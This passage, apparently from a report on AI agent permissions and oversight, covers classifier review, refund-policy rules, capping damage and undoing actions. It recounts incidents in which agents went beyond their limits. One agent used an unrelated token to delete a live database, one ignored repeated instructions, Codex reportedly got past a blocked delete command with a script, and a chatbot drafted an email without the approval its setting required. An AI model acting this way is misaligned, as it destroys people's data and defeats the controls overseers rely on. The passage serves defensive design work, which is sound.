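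A careful developer who wants to keep approving commands by hand now has to opt out of automated review. OpenAI was more cautious, at least in mid-2026, when Michael and Roesner found that Auto-review was off by default in Codex.

### What people still do

Someone has to tell the classifier what to trust. By default, it trusts only the folder the agent is working in and the code repositories linked to it, so it may block a routine upload to the company's own storage. Anthropic asks organisations to describe their trusted repositories, storage and internal websites in ordinary prose, and to name their production systems, meaning those that customers or staff depend on.

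Claude Code can draft this description from the project and recent sessions. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole and can edit it afterwards. A hurried user could accept it by reflex, as people do with permission prompts, and this one decision would affect many later actions.

People also write rules of different strengths:

- A deny rule in an organisation's managed settings blocks matching actions before the classifier considers them, and nobody can override it.
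- A "hard deny" entry tells the classifier to refuse an action whatever the user says. Anthropic puts sending sensitive data outside the organisation in this group by default.
- A "soft deny" entry can give way when the user clearly asks for that exact action, or when an allow entry makes an exception.
- An ask rule sends the action to a person even in auto mode.

An administrator who confuses these could leave a gap, because a developer's own allow entry can override the organisation's soft deny. Replacing a built-in list also removes its protections, unless the administrator sets the software to keep the defaults. Hard-deny entries still depend on a model interpreting prose correctly, so Anthropic recommends managed deny rules for actions that must never run.

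When the classifier blocks something the user wants, the user has to give specific permission. "You can force-push" isn't enough, but naming the branch may be enough. Users can also set limits during the conversation, such as telling the agent to wait for a review before it deploys anything. The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block, but the limit can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, so a deny rule is safer for a limit that has to last.

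Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, as Help Net Security noted in its report on the new default, *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026). Some customers do this. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, leaves auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he told Vorwerck. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people, and Zhou reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. All three keep control of actions that could harm or embarrass them outside their own projects, though they may not be typical customers, since Anthropic chose them for publicity.

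### How much say users have

Michael and Roesner object that users "may have little or no control" over an AI reviewer. In their clearest example, they had set a permission to "Needs approval", but the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking. When they asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to require a prompt every time. Codex let users turn Auto-review off, but only for all tools at once.

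Supporters can reply that Claude Code now gives users a good deal of control. Users can leave auto mode at any time, as Michael and Roesner acknowledge, and can use ask rules to bring back prompts for particular commands. OpenAI publishes the policy its reviewer follows and lets companies and individual users customise it.

This addresses the complaint about settings better than the complaint about judgement. Users can write instructions for the classifier, but they can't be sure how it will apply them to a new case. In most sessions, a refusal gives the name of the rule but no written explanation. Claude Code lists the actions it blocked so that users can correct false alarms, but actions it wrongly approved aren't on that list, and users may discover those mistakes only from the damage. A manager who wants to be certain of seeing every payment above $5,000 still has to write a rule for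 it.

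## The case for people writing the rules in advance

Supporters of written rules want a person to decide once, in writing, what an agent may do. A machine then applies that decision without having to interpret what that person meant.

South expects approval requests to run into the thousands and considers it impossible for people to approve every action. In his example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will get the most clicks. Within seconds, the agent may make hundreds of calls to pause campaigns, change bids and transfer funds. The company could instead set limits beforehand, such as a total budget, a list of approved targets and a maximum rate of calls, and have software refuse anything outside them.

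The argument also applies to many actions that supporters of human approval would still send to a person to approve. If a supervisor approves every refund under $200 to a customer with a valid order, the company already has a rule and is paying the supervisor to apply it by hand.

South also acknowledges that granting permission in advance conflicts with least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access it needs. Nobody knows exactly what a flexible agent will need, so a rule writer who doesn't want to interrupt it has a reason to grant too much.

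### Why a fixed rule is easier to check

People can test a fixed rule beforehand, and with some policy languages, software can check every possible request at once. Cedar, a language for access rules, comes with a tool that turns a policy into logical formulas for a solver to analyse. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, use it to compare a policy with "floors" and "ceilings". A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow. A ceiling is the widest set of requests that it may allow. If *F* is the floor, *C* is the ceiling and *A* is the set of requests the policy actually allows, the policy passes when

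*F* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *C*

For an agent that pays refunds, the floor could include every refund under $200 to the buyer, and the ceiling could exclude every refund to anyone else. If the policy fails, the solver can produce a counterexample, such as a refund to a stranger that the policy would allow.

Nobody can prove that an automated reviewer will never allow a given action. Anthropic, for example, could only estimate its classifier's miss rate.

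The proof is only as reliable as the floors and ceilings. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets her band members download her new album. If the policy's vocabulary records only that a user is a "band member", members of any band can download it. Every later check uses the same vocabulary and can't detect the mistake, so someone has to notice it when approving the terms.

### Writing the rules for a refund agent

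Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle refunds. The rule writer begins with the agent's tasks, which are to look up an order, pay a refund and tell the customer the outcome. In Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio similarly advises teams to start by writing down the three or four things an agent needs to do and to limit it to those.

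The writer then lists the resources each task needs. This agent needs to read orders and delivery records, call the refund function and send email to the address on the order. It doesn't need payroll or the rest of the customer database. The writer can check the list by removing an item and seeing whether the agent can still do its job. *Aletheia* (2026) does this for coding agents, whose projects often contain rules that request permissions. It removes a permission, reruns the task and tests the resulting program instead of relying on the agent's claim to have finished. A permission the agent can do without is suspicious, although a different task might need it.

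The policy denies everything that isn't on the list. For the actions that are, the writer has to turn the shop's refund terms into rules. The agent may refund a buyer up to $200 within 30 days of delivery, and a supervisor decides on larger refunds of up to $1,000. The time limit doesn't apply to products under recall. A first draft might look like this:

```
total   = this refund + earlier refunds on the same order
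in_time = delivered within the last 30 days

deny   if total > price paid
ask    if payee is the buyer and in_time and total > $200 and total <= $1,000
allow  if payee is the buyer and in_time and total <= $200
allow  if product is under recall
otherwise deny
```

The software checks these lines from top to bottom and applies the first that matches. Earlier refunds on the order count toward the draft's limits, so the agent can't get around a limit by splitting a refund. The price, buyer, delivery date and recall status have to come from the shop's own records, because planted text could lead the agent to report that an ordinary toaster is under recall.

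To test the draft, the writer can replay last quarter's refunds and compare the policy's answers with what staff decided. This is a good way to find rules that would block legitimate refunds. But it can't expose a harmful refund that nobody has ever tried, so the writer also needs invented requests, including some that the policy should refuse. In these examples, no refund exceeds the price paid:

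| Refund request | Right answer | Draft's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $60 to the buyer after 10 days | Allow | Allow |
| $60 to the buyer after 45 days | Deny | Deny |
| $60 to the buyer after 45 days, product under recall | Allow | Allow |
| $350 to the buyer after 10 days | Ask | Ask |
| $60 to someone else after 10 days | Deny | Deny |
| $900 to someone else after 45 days, product under recall | Deny | **Allow** |

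The draft would send $900 for a recalled coffee machine to a person who never bought one. The shop wanted a recall to lift the time limit, but the separate recall rule lifts the limits on payee and amount as well. To repair it, the writer deletes that rule and moves the exception into the definition of "in time":

```
in_time = delivered within the last 30 days or product is under recall
```

The $900 refund to a stranger now matches no rule, so the software denies it. If the buyer asks for the same refund, the request goes to a supervisor. The writer should then run every test again, because a fix can break something else.

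It is easy to write a policy that permits more than intended. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, describe a requirement that finance managers pay invoices only during business hours, and that the invoices be approved unless the request comes from the corporate network. If someone writes the network exception as a separate rule, managers on that network can also pay outside business hours. The policy is still valid in the Cedar policy language, and the error is hard to spot by reading it.

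The policy then runs in log-only mode. The software records what it would have decided but blocks nothing, so staff still approve each refund. Real requests bring up cases that the tests missed, such as a gift recipient who wants the refund paid to her own account.

When the shop starts enforcing the policy, it also has to test the software that applies it. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds a model and runs its tool calls, lists ways correct rules can fail. An old "always allow" answer may override a newer deny rule. The settings interface may accept the agent's own credential, which would let the agent change its rules. The study's suggested test is to call that interface with a person's credential and then with the agent's, and confirm that only the person's works. The harness behind the study doesn't yet meet the study's requirement that deny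 rules take effect before any other check.

A person will still need to decide some exceptions, such as a refund for a loyal customer whose mixer failed on day 31. South describes an agent that spends several weeks setting up accounts and equipment for a new employee. When a signing bonus exceeds the policy limit, the agent asks the right person through a separate channel and carries on with the rest of the work. The refund agent could do the same. If the same exception keeps coming up, the shop should change the rule and test it again, because a hastily added allow rule can create another hole like the recall exception.

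Finally, the shop has to review the rules as its business changes and remove the agent's access when it retires the agent. South warns that cancelling an agent's current credentials isn't enough, because its registration and trust relationships with other systems may remain, and an attacker could use them later. He wants companies to delete the agent's identity and remove it from every access list, much as they would for a departing employee.

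### How broad people's rules are

In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command. Another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A developer who allows every command that starts with "python" may be thinking only of the project's test script.

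Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that was far too broad. If they are shares of rule writers, about half did. Either result counts against relying on people to write good rules.

However, many of these developers were probably trying to stop the prompts and get on with their work. A security team that writes rules as part of its job might do better. Anthropic also published the figures to support its case for automated review. One of its customers, Garner Health, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees so that its software development no longer depends on hand-written lists of allowed commands.

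One vendor's survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, reported by Help Net Security in October 2026, suggests that many organisations put little effort into writing rules. Most respondents agreed that limiting what AI can access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter named explicitly defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, which put it last. Instructions and constraints built into the AI ranked near the top, along with outside containment and human oversight. Respondents could name only two controls, so some of the others may also write rules.

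Nandakumara argues that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the workflow that made it useful, so organisations plan to restrict it once they understand it better. "That day rarely comes," he says. His employer benefits from this explanation because it sells software that restricts access, but the explanation matches the difficulty South identified.

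Respondents to another vendor's survey were more confident in their agents' limits than their practices justified. Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than necessary, but only 33% of agents had least-privilege access. The rest relied on broader standing permissions that people reviewed periodically, rarely or never. *New Cequence & EMA Research*, a press release from the vendor, Cequence Security, gives the 33% as a share of enterprises, not agents. In a third survey, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions.

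### Why access reviews remove so little

Companies already use access reviews to find permissions that are too broad. Managers go through a list of who can use what and confirm or revoke each item. Many firms must do these reviews regularly under regulations such as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

Access reviews produce poor results. In *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) asked ten experts what share of authorisations in medium-sized and large organisations is excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. In a real case they cite, reviewers revoked only 1.2%. The comparison is rough because the experts were not estimating for that organisation, but the gap is very large.

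This is partly because a large organisation may have hundreds of reviewers and hundreds of thousands of authorisations. The reviewers are typically department heads with other work to do, and the names of roles often don't reveal what they allow. Reviewers also have a reason to leave access in place, since they may hear within the hour if they wrongly revoke it but may never hear if they wrongly confirm it.

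*Rethinking User Access Certifications*, from ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, recommends tracking the percentage of permissions that each review removes. If reviewers remove two of 25 permissions, the figure is 8%. Where reviews lead to few changes, ISACA suggests considering less frequent ones. That makes sense if the access was already right, but reviewers who confirm everything without reading it would produce the same low percentage. A company should therefore have someone check a sample properly before reviewing less often.

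Baumer and colleagues also tested whether a different default would help. They had 102 students review access for a fictitious marketing department, using software that preselected "accept", "reject" or nothing. The defaults significantly changed how much access the students revoked, saved time and reduced frustration. But Baumer and colleagues concluded that improving the overall quality of decisions would take more advanced measures.

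Reviewing an agent's rules could be easier than reviewing a person's access, because the decision log shows which permissions the agent has used. The shop could also give each rule an expiry date, so that access would end if nobody completed the review. Expiry might sometimes stop legitimate refunds, but the shop would find out quickly.

### Rules drafted by language models

If people write rules badly, a model could write them instead. South proposes that AI translate instructions such as "help me with the report, but don't access confidential data" into formal rules. The user would approve the instruction, and software would enforce the rules. This would save a lot of work, but the user would not have checked those rules.

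In *RAISE*, Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 one attempt to turn each of 375 written requirements into a Cedar policy. Astra produced valid Cedar for 97.9% of the requirements and Opus 5 for 100%, but only 33.6% of Astra's policies and 30.7% of Opus 5's passed every check on what they should allow and refuse. Passing every check is a strict standard, and both models passed roughly 70% of the individual checks. The standard still seems fair for access rules, because the draft refund policy gave the right answer to five of the six test requests and would still have sent $900 to a stranger.

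Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), who work at Apple, found similar problems with Rego, another policy language, in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*. They used a model to translate 372 access requirements into Rego. With a single prompt, 15.3% of the policies compiled, passed a style check and gave the right answers in tests of what they should allow and refuse. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy then built a process that splits each requirement into parts, such as who may do what and under which conditions, and checks those parts against the organisation's own vocabulary before a model writes any code. This raised the share of policies that passed all three checks to 50.3%.

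Many of the faulty policies would look fine to a hurried reader. Some apply a rule meant for "the assigned nurse" to every nurse, and others drop a condition such as "for their team". When the requirement was a prohibition, 62.5% of the policies written with the single prompt were wrong, often because they left out the active deny rule, compared with 12.5% of those from the longer process. Both figures are exact eighths, so they may come from very few cases.

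Automatic tests can miss such errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) reports that the developers of an earlier system planted errors in correct policies, and that the system's five tests caught only 9.2% of them. Tests of this kind check for internal faults, such as duplicate rules or rules that both allow and deny the same access, so a policy can pass them and still give access to the wrong person.

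Accuracy figures can also understate how well a system works, because there is often more than one correct way to write a rule. In the same paper, the new system's output exactly matched the human annotations for only 30–64% of sentences, but it was faithful to the meaning of 95.7% of the 714 sentences. The checks in *RAISE* avoid this problem by testing which requests a policy allows, whatever its wording.

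Vatsa and colleagues got much better results by breaking up the work. Their system, AutoCedar, divides a set of requirements into small conditions and shows each one in plain English, next to the sentence it came from, for a reviewer to approve or reject. It also flags questions the requirements leave open, such as whether a list of permitted cases is complete. The system then calculates the floors and ceilings from the approved conditions, and a model drafts a policy. If the policy fails a check, the system reports to the model whether the policy allowed too much or too little and provides a counterexample where there is one.

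In a test on 200 cases, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the intended requests in 178, or 89%, compared with 66% when the same model wrote the policy directly. AutoCedar returned a policy in 197 cases, so 19 policies passed all its checks but were still wrong. The solver can confirm that a policy matches the approved conditions, but it can't check whether the reviewer approved the right ones. The reviewer can also be another model, which saves people time, but then no person has checked the conditions against what the organisation wants.

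### What researchers propose and what products offer

People who write good rules still need a product that accepts them. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents with 21 research proposals from 2024 to 2026 for letting users set an agent's permissions. They looked in particular for little effort for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that always gives the same answer to the same request.

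Twelve proposals reduced the user's effort, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting them from context. Eleven gave the rules some formal basis, and twelve had predictable enforcement. Of the twelve that reduced effort, five also emphasised predictable enforcement and two had formal rules, but no proposal fully achieved all three. Michael and Roesner think a system with all three is technically feasible, since the proposals already combine them in pairs.

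The commercial agents largely lacked these qualities. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action covered by a permission setting, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant approval in advance. In its agent mode, which used a remote browser, they couldn't set any permissions, and the agent opened Gmail freely.

Most of the commercial agents let users change or revoke permissions later, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly did. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, was an exception among the products. Users couldn't withdraw its access to a folder within the app once they had granted it, and an old session kept that access when reopened. Some of this may have changed since Michael and Roesner's tests.

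### Better tools, templates and specialist authors

Supporters of written rules can reply that most of these failures come from asking the wrong people to write rules with poor tools. A developer in the middle of a task is in a poor position to decide which commands are safe. A security team could write rules for the whole company and test them against past sessions. Those rules could allow the project's test script without allowing everything else Python can do.

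But specialists often don't know the business. A security engineer can write a correct Cedar policy without knowing that the shop refunds people who received its products as gifts. The refund manager knows this but can't read Cedar. AutoCedar states its conditions in plain English, so the manager can approve them and leave the code to the engineer and the solver. AutoCedar also records which sentence led to which condition. If a reviewer later finds a mistake in one condition, only the parts that depend on it need another review.

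Task templates like those in Silverlock's model can reduce the work further. Models also do better when the job is narrower. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers report that a model trained on about a thousand cases solved nearly all new combinations of requirements within one organisation's fixed vocabulary. The organisation was synthetic, though, and a real company's vocabulary is rarely so consistent.

Ordinary users don't have a security team, so they need rules in terms they already understand. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) organises rules around everyday consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which South describes, applies a similar idea to a single task. The user's instruction becomes a signed record. If the user has authorised the task in advance, the agent can complete a purchase alone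 only when the purchase meets the instruction's conditions exactly.

This reply is plausible, but its best evidence comes from benchmarks where someone had already written down what the policy should do. For the refund agent, deciding whether a gift recipient counts as a customer may be harder than writing the rule. Nandakumara advises starting with the agent that can reach the data whose loss would hurt the company most, and enforcing one boundary this quarter instead of waiting for a perfect policy. Even a well-tested rule may contain a mistake like the recall exception, so the shop would also be wise to cap what the agent can pay out in a day.

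## The case for limiting the damage an agent can do

A daily cap on refunds would protect the shop even if nobody had noticed the mistake in its rules. Supporters of the fourth view want more protection of this kind. They expect every check to fail sometimes, since tired people approve requests without reading them and Anthropic's classifier missed about one in six real cases of overreach. They want people to focus on limiting the damage from those failures.

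Silverlock describes much current work as an attempt to make each access decision smarter. He would instead reduce what the agent can do, "so there is less to judge in the first place." The cyber agencies that called for human approval of high-impact actions take a similar position in the same guidance, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced on 1 May. In a passage that the security association ASIS quotes, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency.

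### The parts of the blast radius

Designers can't make a model infallible, but they can reduce an agent's blast radius, the most damage it could do before someone stops it, by changing:

- what the agent's credentials can reach, such as one table or a whole database;
- how long those credentials work;
- how fast the agent can act;
- whether someone can undo its actions;
- how long people take to stop it, including the time before anyone reads an alert.

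Suppose the shop's agent can refund up to $200 at a time and issues 30 refunds a minute. Something goes wrong, and staff take 20 minutes to notice and stop it. If every refund is wrong and for the full amount, the loss is

$200 × 30 × 20 = $120,000

Now suppose the shop caps refunds at $5,000 a day, and software outside the agent keeps the running total. The agent reaches the cap after 25 refunds, which takes 50 seconds, and can't pay out anything more that day. The shop can lose at most $5,000 for each day the problem lasts, or the amount from the first calculation if that is smaller.

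| Time to notice and stop | Largest loss without a cap | Largest loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | $120,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 minutes | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| Two days | $17,280,000 | $10,000 |
| One day | $8,640,000 | $5,000 |

Halving the stopping time halves the loss if there is no cap, but with the cap, stopping the agent after 10 minutes instead of 20 saves nothing because the agent reaches the daily limit within the first minute. Faster stopping helps only if staff can act within 50 seconds or if the problem would otherwise run into another day. The table is also based on a cap that covers any 24-hour period. If the cap resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong at 11:50 p.m. can pay out $10,000 in 20 minutes.

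A credential that expires after ten minutes would limit the uncapped loss to $60,000 even if nobody noticed the problem. If the shop held each refund for 30 minutes before sending the money, staff who stopped the agent after 20 minutes would have ten minutes to start cancelling refunds before any money went out, and the shop might lose nothing. If they stopped the agent after ten minutes, they would have 20.

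### Two deleted databases

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Jer Crane, the founder, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It looked for another credential and found a token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete storage. The agent used it to delete a volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups that Railway kept with the volume. Crane's latest recoverable backup was three months old.

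When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. An explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of what caused the action, but Anthropic lists the same mistake, treating a shared resource as if it were only for testing, among the reasons agents take dangerous actions.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the broadest access Railway offers. Crane complained that customers couldn't restrict tokens. Abdelwahab replies that they could limit a token to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Those limits restrict where a token works, but Crane also wanted to limit which operations it permits.

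Crane also could not undo the deletion. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its programming interface, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). By then, car rental firms had faced customers on a Saturday morning without records of their bookings, and Crane had spent the day helping to reconstruct the records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

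Railway (2026) announced on 1 May the same 48-hour delay for deletions made through the programming interface. Abdelwahab says the company now also delays deleting backups and plans to make each token's level of access clearer.

The other deletion, described in Alexey Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, happened two months earlier. Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a second website with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud systems and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. He added the site to the setup that ran his course platform, DataTalks.Club, against the agent's advice, because doing so would save perhaps $5–10 a month.

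Grigorev's state file was on an old computer, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began building duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file across, and the agent unpacked it into the working folder without his noticing. The agent then proposed a command that deletes everything listed in the state file, and he let it run. The file now listed the live database, so the command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automatic snapshots.

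Grigorev had a chance to stop this command. He knew Terraform well enough to teach it, but the command looked reasonable to him because he didn't know that the state file had changed. He later admitted that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" (Fortune, 2026).

Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours. He then turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and Amazon's cloud, moved the state file to shared storage, and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. He also stopped letting agents run Terraform commands. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he says the new website now has its own Terraform project.

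Other evidence suggests that deletion is a common kind of damage. The data security company Cyera studied public incident reports for *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, and a Russian news site gives some of the figures in *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*. Of 344 incidents involving companies, 137 caused real damage, 65 of them through deleted data. Cyera estimates that mandatory human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344. That supports the case for approval rather than this one, but the estimate depends on people refusing the right requests, which Grigorev didn't do.

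### Keeping the agent away from live systems

A sandbox can keep an agent away from live systems. In IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI*, Meghan Hollis of the research firm Gartner says organisations can build one from ordinary network controls and firewall rules. Someone has to decide which files go inside and which outside addresses the agent may contact. A person can then test the sandbox by trying to reach the live database and an unapproved website from inside it, and both attempts should fail. Hollis also recommends looking for open ports and back doors.

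A copied folder isn't necessarily isolated from the original. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a developer who told an agent to work on copies, not the originals. The test copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to other locations, in this case the live files. When the agent cleaned up the copy, it followed the junctions and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. It also destroyed the stored versions that Git, the version-control system, would have used to restore them. The story comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so some details may be wrong. Even so, searching a copy for links to outside folders is an easy test to run.

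Test and live systems also need separate credentials. In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of an app that the business community SaaStr was building. SaaStr says the database held records on 1,206 executives, and that the agent had been told eleven times in capital letters not to make changes. Development work and the live app shared one database. Replit's chief executive announced that the platform would automatically separate development and live databases, according to Fortune (2025), and Replit now lets its agent read live data through a read-only copy.

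For each agent, a person should decide whether it needs live data and, if so, whether read access is enough. They should try a harmless change to the live system with the test credential and confirm that the system rejects it. They should also search the agent's environment for other credentials, because even if PocketOS had given its agent a properly restricted test credential, the token in the unrelated file would still have worked.

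Short-lived access makes forgotten credentials less dangerous. In Silverlock's design, each task gets a credential that expires by the time the task ends and works only with a key held by software outside the model. Someone has to set the allowed resources and maximum lifetime for each type of task. Silverlock doesn't let renewals extend that maximum, because a ten-minute limit means little if the software can keep renewing it. A tester can save a credential and try to use it after it expires. The tester should also try an unexpired credential from another machine without the key.

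### Capping money and speed

A spending cap needs an amount, a period and a decision about what happens when the agent reaches it. If a shop usually refunds $3,000 a day, a daily cap of $5,000 leaves room for a busy day. During a product recall, honest customers might use up the cap by mid-morning, and a supervisor would have to approve further refunds or raise the cap. The supervisor should check the recent refunds before raising it, since a faulty agent could also have used it up.

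The cap should apply to the combined refunds of all copies of the agent. Suppose the agent has paid out $4,800, and two copies each try to refund $200. If the software reads the total twice before recording either payment, it allows both and breaks the cap. The software should reserve the money before it approves a refund. The shop can test this by submitting 30 refunds of $200 at once in a test account and checking that exactly 25 go through.

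A rate cap gives people time to react. At two refunds a minute instead of 30, the agent would take twelve and a half minutes to reach its $5,000 daily limit, and staff who stopped it after ten minutes would save some of the money. The shop has to set the cap high enough to avoid a queue at busy times.

Agents can also run up bills without making payments themselves. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), a study of reported failures by coding agents, lists 48 incidents that directly caused financial loss, about 9% of the total, mostly because agents set up more computing resources than the work needed. A cap on refunds wouldn't limit a cloud bill, so an agent that can rent servers needs a separate limit on server use. The study covers only reported failures, so it can't show how often agents overspend.

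### Making mistakes reversible

Delayed deletion hides data from ordinary use but keeps it temporarily so that it can be restored. Whoever sets the delay should consider when staff will notice a mistaken deletion. With a 48-hour delay, a deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday becomes permanent at 5 p.m. on Sunday, before most offices reopen. A longer delay uses more storage and keeps data that the company may have had good reason to remove. Someone should also decide who can delete data permanently before the delay ends, since an agent with that power could bypass the delay.

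Staff can test the delay by deleting an unneeded item through every available route and restoring it each time. A test of Railway's dashboard alone would have passed before the PocketOS incident. Railway's documentation also describes a command for deleting files that won't run for an AI agent. This may prevent some accidents, but the PocketOS agent called the programming interface directly instead of using the tools Railway had designed for people.

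*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for agents that respond to cyberattacks, decides what an agent may do alone based on whether the action can be reversed. The agent can isolate a suspicious email but needs human authorisation to wipe data. It must also write a script to reverse each action it proposes, and the software simulates the action on a copy of the network before carrying it out. The simulation might show, for example, that the action would cut off the network's only working DNS server, which computers need to find one another by name. Because the agent whose judgement is in question also writes the reversal script, people should run that script in the simulation too.

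Backups matter when the delay runs out or doesn't work. The agent's credentials must not let it change or delete the backups, and a person has to decide how much recent work is acceptable to lose. Restoring from a nightly backup can lose almost a day of orders, and the three months at stake for PocketOS was far too much.

Grigorev now tests his backups every night. After the 2 a.m. backup, a program builds a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to check that the database works. The program then stops the database but keeps it until the next night, so he has a recent replacement ready. This test would reveal a backup that can't be restored, but it doesn't prove that every record is correct.

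A failed backup makes data loss worse, whether or not an agent caused the loss. Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* describes how a Swedish reality show lost its finished season. Newspaper sources blamed an agent. The broadcaster's programme director blamed human factors and a failed backup system, but did not entirely rule out AI. The raw footage survived, but the producers have to edit the season again.

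### Stopping the agent and testing the stop

To stop an agent, besides closing its window, people have to block new actions, revoke its credentials, cancel queued actions and stop any other agents it started. Open connections may also outlast the credential used to create them. Silverlock's design addresses a similar problem, which arises when an agent's limits are tightened in the middle of a task. Each component clears its cached decisions and confirms the new limits, the network closes or rechecks open connections, and the software releases no protected data until every confirmation arrives.

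An organisation has to decide who can stop an agent without asking permission first. In Help Net Security's article on agent permissions, Nandakumara makes the head of information security responsible for how quickly someone can stop an agent. The organisation can measure this with a drill in which an agent does harmless work in a test account and someone on duty, who doesn't know about the drill, has to stop it. The time should run from the first wrong action until the last credential and queued action stop working, because damage can continue until then.

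Such tests should use data that nobody needs. *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, from Tom's Hardware, describes an agent testing a script meant to protect important folders. The script correctly identified the developer's home directory as dangerous to delete. The test's cleanup step then used the same variable name for its own target and deleted that directory. The developer, Sebastien Guillemot, stopped the process too late to prevent the loss, but he later recovered most of the data.

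### What the limits cost

Limits take work to maintain and make agents less useful. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and tasks that need the network or the host computer break the isolation. Grigorev now runs every Terraform command himself, so he has taken back some of the work he once delegated. He told Rootly that separate cloud accounts for development and live systems would be excessive for one person, but that he would use them if he had a team for each service.

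This is a reasonable objection to applying every limit to every agent. A one-person website doesn't need the safeguards of a bank. But some limits cost little compared with the loss they prevent. Grigorev's original setup saved him at most $10 a month, and he risked losing coursework he couldn't replace. Limits can also give an agent more freedom. If a sandbox contains only disposable copies, the agent can be allowed to make mistakes there, so it doesn't need approval for every command. Most of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed were more willing to grant access on those terms.

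Grigorev came to prefer access boundaries to lists of forbidden commands. He cites a social media post reporting that the coding agent Codex, after a rule blocked its deletion command, wrote a Python program that deleted the files anyway. An agent that can't reach the live database couldn't delete data there with a similar program, so a boundary may need less upkeep than a growing list of commands.

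### Harm that stays within the limits

An agent that makes $5,000 of improper refunds every day never exceeds its cap, but after 30 days the shop has lost $150,000, more than in the original 20-minute failure. Money limits also don't cover other harm, such as rude emails to customers. Small decisions can also combine, as they did for Grigorev, who thought that sharing a setup, moving a file and cleaning up duplicates were each reasonable.

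Designers can respond with limits that take earlier actions into account. The shop could add a monthly cap on refunds and a smaller one for each customer. Silverlock's rule likewise closes the support route after a protected read, and the agent can't reopen it during that task. But someone has to anticipate which combinations of actions matter, and Silverlock admits that broad restrictions will block harmless work, especially at first. Someone therefore still has to compare refunds with orders to catch slow losses, and the cap only limits how much the shop loses before that review.

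### What nobody can take back

Undoing an agent's actions works poorly outside the organisation's own systems. *Parallax* (2026) describes a design that saves a resource's state before an agent changes it, so that the change can be reversed if every earlier check fails. The design can restore a deleted file, but it can't guarantee to reverse an action with outside effects, such as sending an email with the customer list attached.

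*L3M* (2026), software for running agents, allows some irreversible actions if a person has limited their reach beforehand. For instance, an agent may fetch pages only from approved websites. This reduces the places data could go, but a web request can still carry private information to an approved site.

The best reply is to limit what an agent can learn and what it can send afterwards. A support agent could open one customer's record at a time, with an hourly cap, so a leak would expose only some customers. In Silverlock's finance example, the agent can still post a result after reading the accounts, but the result has a fixed size and format, with a status and totals but no free-text field where the agent could insert account details.

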